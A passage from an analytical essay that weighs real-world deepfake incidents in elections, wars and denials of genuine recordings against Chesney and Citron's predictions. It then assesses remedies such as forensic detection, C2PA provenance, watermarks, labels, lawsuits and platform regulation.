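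In the official results, Smer finished about five percentage points ahead of Progressive Slovakia, a lead of nearly 150,000 votes. To account for that lead, the recording would have had to move almost 75,000 voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. It had perhaps 130,000 known views, some of them repeat views and many presumably by people who already disliked Šimečka. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* suggests instead that the recording brought disenchanted voters to the polls, but describes its analysis as speculative. That explanation would require even more people, because a new voter adds only one vote to the gap, while a voter who switches parties adds two. The fake is therefore unlikely to have decided which party came first, though nobody knows how many people heard it in private.

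De Nadal and Jančárik attribute Fico's victory to older causes, such as sympathy for Russia and fatigue with the war in Ukraine. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half believed claims that someone was manipulating the vote. De Nadal and Jančárik argue that these conditions made the public receptive to the deepfake. But much of the audience already believed what the recording seemed to prove, so it had fewer opinions to change.

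A more polished forgery appeared in Ireland late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before the presidential election. A Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An AI-generated newsreader announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and an AI-generated Connolly confirmed it to a fake crowd. A fake correspondent then said that there would be no vote and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president. Connolly went on to win the election.

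In 2025, an AI-generated video falsely showed Catherine Connolly quitting Ireland's presidential race. Facebook users viewed it almost 30,000 times and shared it nearly 200 times in just under 12 hours (The Irish Times, *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race*, 2025). Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the account that posted it on Wednesday after a newspaper contacted the company. The video also drew tens of thousands of views on X (Irish Examiner, *'Malicious deepfake'*). Connolly condemned it as an attempt to mislead voters. A disinformation researcher discussed the video on RTÉ news that evening, and Culloty (2025), in *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation*, reports his view that it was notably more sophisticated than earlier examples.

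A poll published the week before had put Connolly on 38 per cent and Humphreys on 20, and Connolly won by a landslide, so the video did not change the result. She could still have lost votes because of it, since supporters who thought the election was off had no reason to vote. Turnout was 45.8 per cent, 1.9 points higher than in 2018, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. Mass abstention is therefore unlikely, but a small loss of votes is possible.

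The lie about Connolly was also easy to refute. She only had to say that she was still running, and the polling stations opened on Friday. Šimečka had to convince people that a private conversation had never taken place. The video Chesney and Citron imagined, of Macron admitting to corruption, would have posed a problem closer to Šimečka's.

### Silence before the vote

Chesney and Citron thought France's ban on election coverage just before a vote had helped Macron in 2017. Slovakia had a similar rule, a 48-hour moratorium in which the media and politicians were supposed to stay silent, and a fake recording appeared while it was in force. In *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*, the security writer Schneier quotes a report that the rule made the recording difficult to debunk widely.

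The timeline suggests that the moratorium had a more limited effect. Šimečka and Denník N immediately denied that the recording was authentic, and the police, AFP and Facebook had responded within ten hours of its appearance on Harabin's channel. The moratorium did not stop people from writing corrections, but it discouraged broadcasters from carrying them to a mass audience. Marček ignored the moratorium and left his posts up. De Nadal and Jančárik call the rule a remnant of an era when a few media outlets controlled the news. But Slovakia had about 3.5 million Facebook users, so most voters had probably never come across the recording, and a rebuttal on the evening news would have introduced them to the accusation.

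Ireland had dropped its own broadcasting ban a year before the fake bulletin. *Read our Guidelines for broadcast coverage of electoral events* (2025), from the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, confirms that a duty of additional care had replaced it. Broadcasters may now cover candidates, issues and breaking news until the polls close, according to RadioToday's *New guidelines issued for Irish broadcasters ahead of election* (2025). Connolly's quick rebuttal did not depend on this reform. The old ban began only at 2 pm on the day before polling, according to BBC News' *No broadcast moratorium for Irish general elections*, so RTÉ could have exposed the fake on Wednesday under either rule. The reform would have mattered if the forger had waited until Thursday evening.

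A silence probably helps a victim if few people have seen the forgery and hurts if many have. Lawmakers have to choose the rule before they know how many people will see a forgery.

### Wars and diplomacy

Chesney and Citron's warning about deepfakes in conflict had an early test in Ukraine. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website. It showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might try this, and Zelensky quickly responded with a video of his own. No unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake. It was crude, with a head that did not match the body, but even a better one would have had to persuade soldiers to trust a website over their commanders.

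Sudan's civil war produced a case much like the essay's imagined recording of Iranian officials plotting murder. War broke out in April 2023 between the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording on X in which al-Burhan seemed to order attacks on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that it was AI-generated.

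Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 106 of the most-liked comments on the post. Of these, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust and 9.4 per cent trust. Suspicion of AI made up only 10.3 per cent of the reasons for distrust, while hostility to the presenter made up 37 per cent. Some commenters who rejected the post thought the recording was real. One of them defended the supposed orders, arguing that the army might as well use buildings its enemy would bomb anyway. People who reject a fake because they dislike the presenter could easily believe one from a presenter they like.

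There is no sign that the recording changed what al-Burhan's army or its enemy did. In the same month, somebody made a fake recording of Hemedti conspiring with civilian politicians. Even after it had been identified as AI-generated, people shared it as real and Sudan's national television helped to spread it.

During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets in a doctored video of a press conference. The video drew hundreds of thousands of views, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real. Neither government is known to have acted on it, and a ceasefire followed within days. The video gave Indians good news, which puts a government under less pressure to act than the inflammatory fakes that Chesney and Citron feared.

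In June 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. US officials said the attempts had failed. Chesney and Citron expected capable governments to check suspicious recordings, but a minister who receives a private message may not think to have it checked, and no outsider will see it and warn them.

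### Genuine recordings called fake

The first well-known case of this kind occurred in Gabon, just as the essay appeared. President Ali Bongo had been abroad for medical treatment since October 2018, and his government released a New Year's address in which he looked stiff and strange. Opponents suggested the video was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and announced a coup, which failed within hours. Forensic tests later found no sign of manipulation in the video.

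The soldiers complained that the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. A genuine video of a sick president could do that even if nobody suspected a fake, though writers on deepfakes often present such suspicion as the cause of the coup. The case was also not an example of the liar's dividend in the strict sense, since Bongo wanted people to believe the recording.

Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, tried to exploit the "liar's dividend" by dismissing a real recording as fake. In July 2023 he claimed that his opponents had used AI to make a leaked recording of him and two other men discussing the 2018 revolution and other politicians. The recording was authentic. Mohamed classified 105 popular comments on Ardol's statement and found that 91.4 per cent expressed distrust and 1.9 per cent believed him. The most common reason for distrust was that the recording,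 with its inside jokes and overlapping voices, was too elaborate for the AI of the time. That reason becomes weaker as voice generators improve, so the same denial might persuade more people today.

Denials have been more successful when people wanted to believe them. Early in the war, supporters of Sudan's army spread a rumour that Hemedti was dead and that any footage of him alive was AI-generated. Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him since the rumour, and 47.4 per cent disbelieved the video or were unsure. Mohamed points out that some Sudanese saw his death as a deserved punishment, and others hoped it would end the war.

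Two denials in September 2025 came from much more senior officials. When reporters asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window, he said it was probably AI, although his own press office had already explained it as maintenance work. He also joked that he might blame AI if something really bad happened. That same week, Venezuela's communications minister suggested that American footage of a deadly strike on a boat was AI-generated. Neither man gained much from his denial, and the Venezuelan government soon condemned the killings, which meant accepting that the strike had happened.

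These cases cannot show how often such denials succeed. A researcher must prove that a recording is genuine before counting its denial as false, so the count will mostly include denials that failed. A politician who successfully passes off a real recording as fake looks like the victim of a forgery, so researchers are likely to miss the case.

De Nadal and Jančárik describe the reverse trick, in which politicians share a forgery and claim to think it is real. When asked where he had found the Slovak recording, Marček told Kőváry Sólymos that he received about 300 messages and posted what he liked. A politician risks little by doing this, because it is very hard to prove that he knew the material was fake.

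### What the counts miss

Sceptics can point out that deepfakes have so far been a small part of a larger disinformation problem. In Sudan, Mohamed found few deepfakes compared with false text and footage taken out of context. The Slovak fake was one item in a long campaign. Marček had earlier posted a cheapfake, a video of soldiers in Bratislava that used only a false caption to pass them off as Americans. They were Italians helping to protect Slovak airspace.

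De Nadal and Jančárik accept much of this but warn that researchers cannot see what people share through encrypted apps, and that many studies cover countries where people trust the news more than Slovaks do. In Kőváry Sólymos's investigation, a search with CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public Facebook pages and groups, found only about 20 posts on the recording in the last week of September, but Slovakia's interior ministry estimated that people had reshared it more than 5,000 times. Others had sent it on by chain email. Public counts may therefore miss most of a forgery's audience. The head of Ireland's electoral commission compared pursuing deepfake videos to "whack-a-mole", RTÉ reported in *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*.

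Even if more people saw the fakes than is known, that would not prove the fakes had a larger effect. If a forgery had decided an election or a battle, its target would have had good reason to protest, as Šimečka, Connolly and Zelensky all did, and there would be a public dispute to examine even if nobody could settle it. The sceptics' case is therefore strong for sudden, decisive events but weaker for gradual change. Ridout fears that voters who cannot tell what is true will decide to believe nothing, and counts of fakes or views would not measure that.

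## How the proposed remedies have fared

Chesney and Citron wrote that there is "no silver bullet" for deepfakes and explained why each remedy they considered would fall short. Those explanations are easier to test than most of the article's warnings because they concern specific obstacles.

### Forensic detection

Forensic detection means judging from a file's content whether somebody faked it. The essay's example is a program that looked for abnormal blinking, which researchers at Dartmouth College and the University at Albany announced in June 2018. People in early deepfakes blinked too rarely because forgers trained their software largely on photographs, few of which show closed eyes. Chesney and Citron predicted that forgers would add normal blinking to the training data. Generators trained on whole videos now routinely reproduce normal blinking.

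Newer detectors look for subtler clues, such as the regular patterns some generators leave when they enlarge an image. Many of these clues come from one family of generators, so a detector can do very well on familiar fakes and badly on new ones. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* reports this gap. SAFE, a detector from 2025, is right about 96 per cent of the time on three standard collections of images, but 88 per cent on images from 13 generators it was not trained on and 59 per cent on unfamiliar subject matter. CoDA, from 2026, scores 91 per cent on the unfamiliar generators and 78 per cent on the unfamiliar subject matter, so detectors are improving, as the essay expected.

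Ordinary handling also weakens the clues. JPEG compression discards fine detail that the eye hardly notices but a detector may need, and photographing a screen replaces the original pixels. In one test, DRCT, a detector from 2024, was right 89.6 per cent of the time overall but only 64.3 per cent of the time on images re-digitised in such ways. DIRE, from 2023, fell from 79.4 to 1.4 per cent. A score so far below chance suggests that DIRE accepted nearly every re-digitised fake as real. Another detector, GramNet, did slightly better on the re-digitised images, but a forger can test a fake on several detectors before posting it.

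Deepfakes in circulation are harder to detect than those made in laboratories. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that people had circulated in 2024 and found that leading open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower on them than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem at scale. The detector in the Canadian election study had a false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent, which would mean 800,000 false alarms a day on a platform that receives 100 million genuine pictures daily.

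Chesney and Citron also feared that fakes would be exposed too late. Software can now score a file for signs of fakery within seconds, but a score of 80 per cent is a poor basis for telling voters that a recording is fake. Fact-checkers still have to find the source, ask the people involved and publish a finding that the public will trust, which took most of a day in Slovakia.

### Digital provenance

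Provenance systems avoid the guesswork by recording a file's history from the start. The essay mentions Truepic, which proposed to log these records on a blockchain. In 2021 Truepic joined Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others to found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard now dominates the field. The standard relies on digital signatures and doesn't require a blockchain.

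When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA, the camera's software records assertions about the picture, such as the time and the camera model. It also computes a hash of the image data, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. The software combines the assertions and the hash in a claim and signs it with a secret key. The resulting package, called a manifest, is stored in the picture file and includes a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches for the key's owner.

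If a picture editor crops the photograph, the editing program adds a second manifest that describes the crop, refers to the first manifest and carries the program's own signature. A reader's software checks the file by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the signed one. It tests the signature with the public key in the certificate, then checks that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer and has not been revoked. If a forger alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the signed one, and the forger cannot sign a new hash as the camera without the camera's secret key.

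A valid manifest shows who signed the file and what the signer recorded about it, but not whether the pictured event took place. A camera that signs its photographs would also sign one of hired actors, or of a deepfake playing on a good screen, and the signature does not cover a caption added later. Signing can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that its multiple-exposure mode could be made to sign a picture from another source.

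The manifest is also easy to lose. A screenshot does not include it, and many platforms remove it when they convert an upload. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* defines a signal's durability as the chance that it survives the processing a file goes through before reaching the viewer. If a manifest has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each repost, and the reposts are independent, it has a 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, chance of surviving five. A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence about whether a picture is genuine, although, as the formula for doubt showed, wider signing makes unsigned recordings easier to deny.

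Watermarks are meant to last longer. Google's SynthID, which OpenAI now also uses, hides a pattern in a generated image's pixels that a matching detector can find. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reports that Google's detector helped debunk a hoax photograph of a hospitalised American senator in July 2026. But a watermark identifies only the output of companies that add one, and anyone can download an open image model such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 and run it outside the company's controls. Researchers have also shown that an attack called MarkNull can strip watermarks from images.

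### Two conditions for provenance

Chesney and Citron thought provenance would work only if nearly every recording device supported it and the big platforms required it for uploads, and they didn't expect either to happen.

Device makers have done more to authenticate photographs than Chesney and Citron expected, though not enough. Leica sold the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in 2023, and Sony and Nikon followed with some of their professional models. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, signs the photographs its camera app takes. Samsung's Galaxy S25, from the same year, attaches credentials only to images edited with its AI tools. Apple's 2025 iPhones did not sign photographs, and most of the world's phones are older than any of these models.

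California now has the kind of legal obligation that Chesney and Citron thought device makers would need. The state's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, passed in 2024. A second law, AB 853, delayed its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms from 1 January 2027 and for makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices from 1 January 2028 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*). Models first produced for sale in the state from 2028 onwards will have to embed provenance data by default where this is technically feasible. Older models are exempt, so the rule will take years to reach most phones in use. It may also affect phones sold elsewhere, because few manufacturers will want to build a separate phone for California.

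SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026, changed the law again by extending it to companies whose generators have fewer than a million monthly users, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Companies must still embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and offer a free tool to read it, but they no longer have to offer users a visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

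The second condition remains unmet. No major platform requires provenance data for uploads, and California will not force one to. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) explains that platforms will have to detect provenance data and show it to users instead of removing it. Chesney and Citron's explanation, that the first platform to reject unsigned files would lose users to its competitors, still seems right. The lack of a strict rule may be for the best, since one would also have shut out genuine footage from old phones and from witnesses who need to stay anonymous.

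Platforms have struggled even to show users where a video came from. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube indicated its origin, and users had to open the description to see it. Wu and colleagues report that since May 2026 YouTube has used more prominent labels and automatically labelled synthetic videos it detects when uploaders fail to disclose them. This fits the essay's forecast that platforms would gradually get better at flagging fakes.

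### What labels do to belief

Labels show viewers provenance data or a detector's result. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested their effect in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union social media posts that paired a true or false claim with a genuine or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on the AI images, and a third saw some images labeled incorrectly.

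The labels helped people reject false claims beside AI images, as intended. Participants rejected 84.9 per cent of these claims when the image was labelled and 82.1 per cent when it was not. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims beside genuine photographs, and less likely to believe true claims beside labelled AI images. They seem to have used the labels to judge whether claims were true, although the labels described only the images, and they still relied on labels when some were wrong.

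Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 on average, compared with 0.47 without labels, on a scale where zero means no ability. The difference is very small and only just statistically significant, so it doesn't show that labels do serious harm. It still matters for the essay because a false claim beside a genuine photograph is a cheapfake, and an effective labelling system might make cheapfakes more convincing.

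Accurate labels can also fail to prevent deception, because viewers who know that software made a video may still think it illustrates a real disaster. Chinese authorities detained a man for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though it carried an AI label.

### Authenticated alibis

For their third and most speculative technical remedy, Chesney and Citron imagined that politicians and celebrities might record nearly every moment of their lives (lifelogging) and pay a company to store and authenticate the data. If a fake appeared, the company could quickly show where the client had been and what they had said. Partnerships with news organisations and platforms would speed up the correction.

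No company appears to sell the "authenticated alibi services" described in "Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War", which would continuously record clients' lives so that they could disprove deepfakes. The nearest products are wearable recorders sold as memory aids, such as Bee, which Amazon bought in 2025. Bee turns conversations into text and discards the audio, so it could not disprove a forged recording. Cameras that use the C2PA provenance standard authenticate single files, but a client would need an unbroken record.

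The idea also has a practical flaw, because an alibi only works against a forgery that names a time and place. The fake conversation between Michal Šimečka and a journalist could have happened on any day, so Šimečka would have needed a log with no gaps, and would have had to let somebody search it. Any hour when he had switched the recorder off would have looked suspicious. A complete log would also stop politicians from falsely denying real recordings, which would be good for the public but would make the service harder to sell to politicians.

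Chesney and Citron worried most about how lifelogging would affect other people. A few heavy lifeloggers would record their friends, colleagues and passers-by, creating what the essay calls a "massive peer-to-peer surveillance network", and employers might start to require the devices. Several American states, including California, already forbid recording a confidential conversation without every participant's consent. People would also soon stop confiding in a senator who recorded every meeting.

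### Suing and prosecuting the maker

In 2019, laws on fraud, defamation and the misuse of a person's likeness already covered many deepfakes. Chesney and Citron expected the difficulty to be finding the maker, who might also be abroad.

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a telephone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Investigators traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, who admitted arranging them. He was easier to pursue than a forger who posts a file through an anonymous foreign account, because telephone companies keep records and he lived in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for disguising the source of the calls, but in June 2025 a jury still acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

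By 2025, 28 American states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections. California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive election content from 120 days before a vote and let candidates sue over it. The law exempted labeled parody, but Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it because the required label would have filled his screen. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment, which protects much false speech.

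Mendez thought the state should rely on counter-speech, in which candidates and journalists answer a falsehood with the truth. That is a sound objection to a four-month ban, though a weaker one at a decisional chokepoint such as the last evening before a vote. A law limited to that evening might be easier to defend in court, but no court could enforce it before the polls opened.

In January 2025, a judge declined to block a similar law in Minnesota that Kohls and a state legislator had challenged. She held that Kohls lacked standing because the law did not cover his labelled parodies, and that the legislator had waited too long to ask for an emergency order. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

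### Making platforms responsible

When the makers of deepfakes are hard to find, a government can turn to the platforms that host them. Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. Chesney and Citron suggested that Congress might withdraw this protection from platforms that don't make reasonable efforts to detect and remove fraudulent material, but they feared that platforms would then delete too much to avoid liability.

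Congress has not made that change to Section 230, which still protects platforms. California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. X joined a challenge to the law, and in August 2025 Judge Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode it, so he did not need to decide the free-speech question.

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the removal rule in May 2026. The essay's main legal obstacle was the need to identify the person who made the image, and victims can now have an image removed without doing so.

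The Act also gives platforms the incentive the essay warned about, to remove lawful material. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a penalty, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune from suit, and the Act gives the person who posted the image no way to appeal. Citron's campaign group, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, welcomed the new crime but criticised the removal rule as open to misuse. Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was. The Act covers only intimate images, so he could not properly use it against political satire, but a platform with 48 hours to decide may not examine every request closely.

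Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a pioneer of image forensics, thinks the fear of removing too much content has too often been used to excuse inaction. He and Citron testified at a congressional hearing on Section 230 in October 2019. Farid argues platforms usually have the means to reduce harm but lack a financial reason to use them. His best evidence is PhotoDNA, a program he developed with Microsoft that recognises known images of child abuse. It worked, but many companies took years to adopt it. Farid wants technology companies held responsible for harmful products, as other manufacturers are. He also co-founded a company that sells deepfake detection and would benefit from such a rule.

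PhotoDNA supports his argument better for known intimate deepfakes than for new political ones. It matches uploads against a list of images that are illegal wherever they appear, and platforms could treat known intimate deepfakes in much the same way. A new political video isn't on any such list, and whether it is fraud or parody depends on its context. Liability would therefore push a platform towards removing both.

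Regulators have also begun to pursue the companies that make deepfake generators, which can be identified even when their users cannot. In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and its sister company xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for using people's personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok. Wu and colleagues note that the commissioner cited news estimates of about 1.8 million such images since late December 2025. Both companies promised independent audits. In the European Union, a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

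The EU's AI Act relies on disclosure for other deepfakes. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide generators have had to add machine-readable marks to the output, and those who use AI to make deepfakes have had to tell the audience that the content is artificial. Companies whose generators were on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) explains. Obviously satirical or artistic works need only a disclosure that does not spoil them, which avoids the problem California had with Kohls's parody.

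These duties bind AI companies, broadcasters and campaigns, which have reputations and money to lose. They do much less to stop the forger in Chesney and Citron's scenario. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and a foreign agent trying to deceive voters with a fake video will not label it. Marks added by the generator might still identify the video as AI-generated if the agent used a commercial system and did not remove them.
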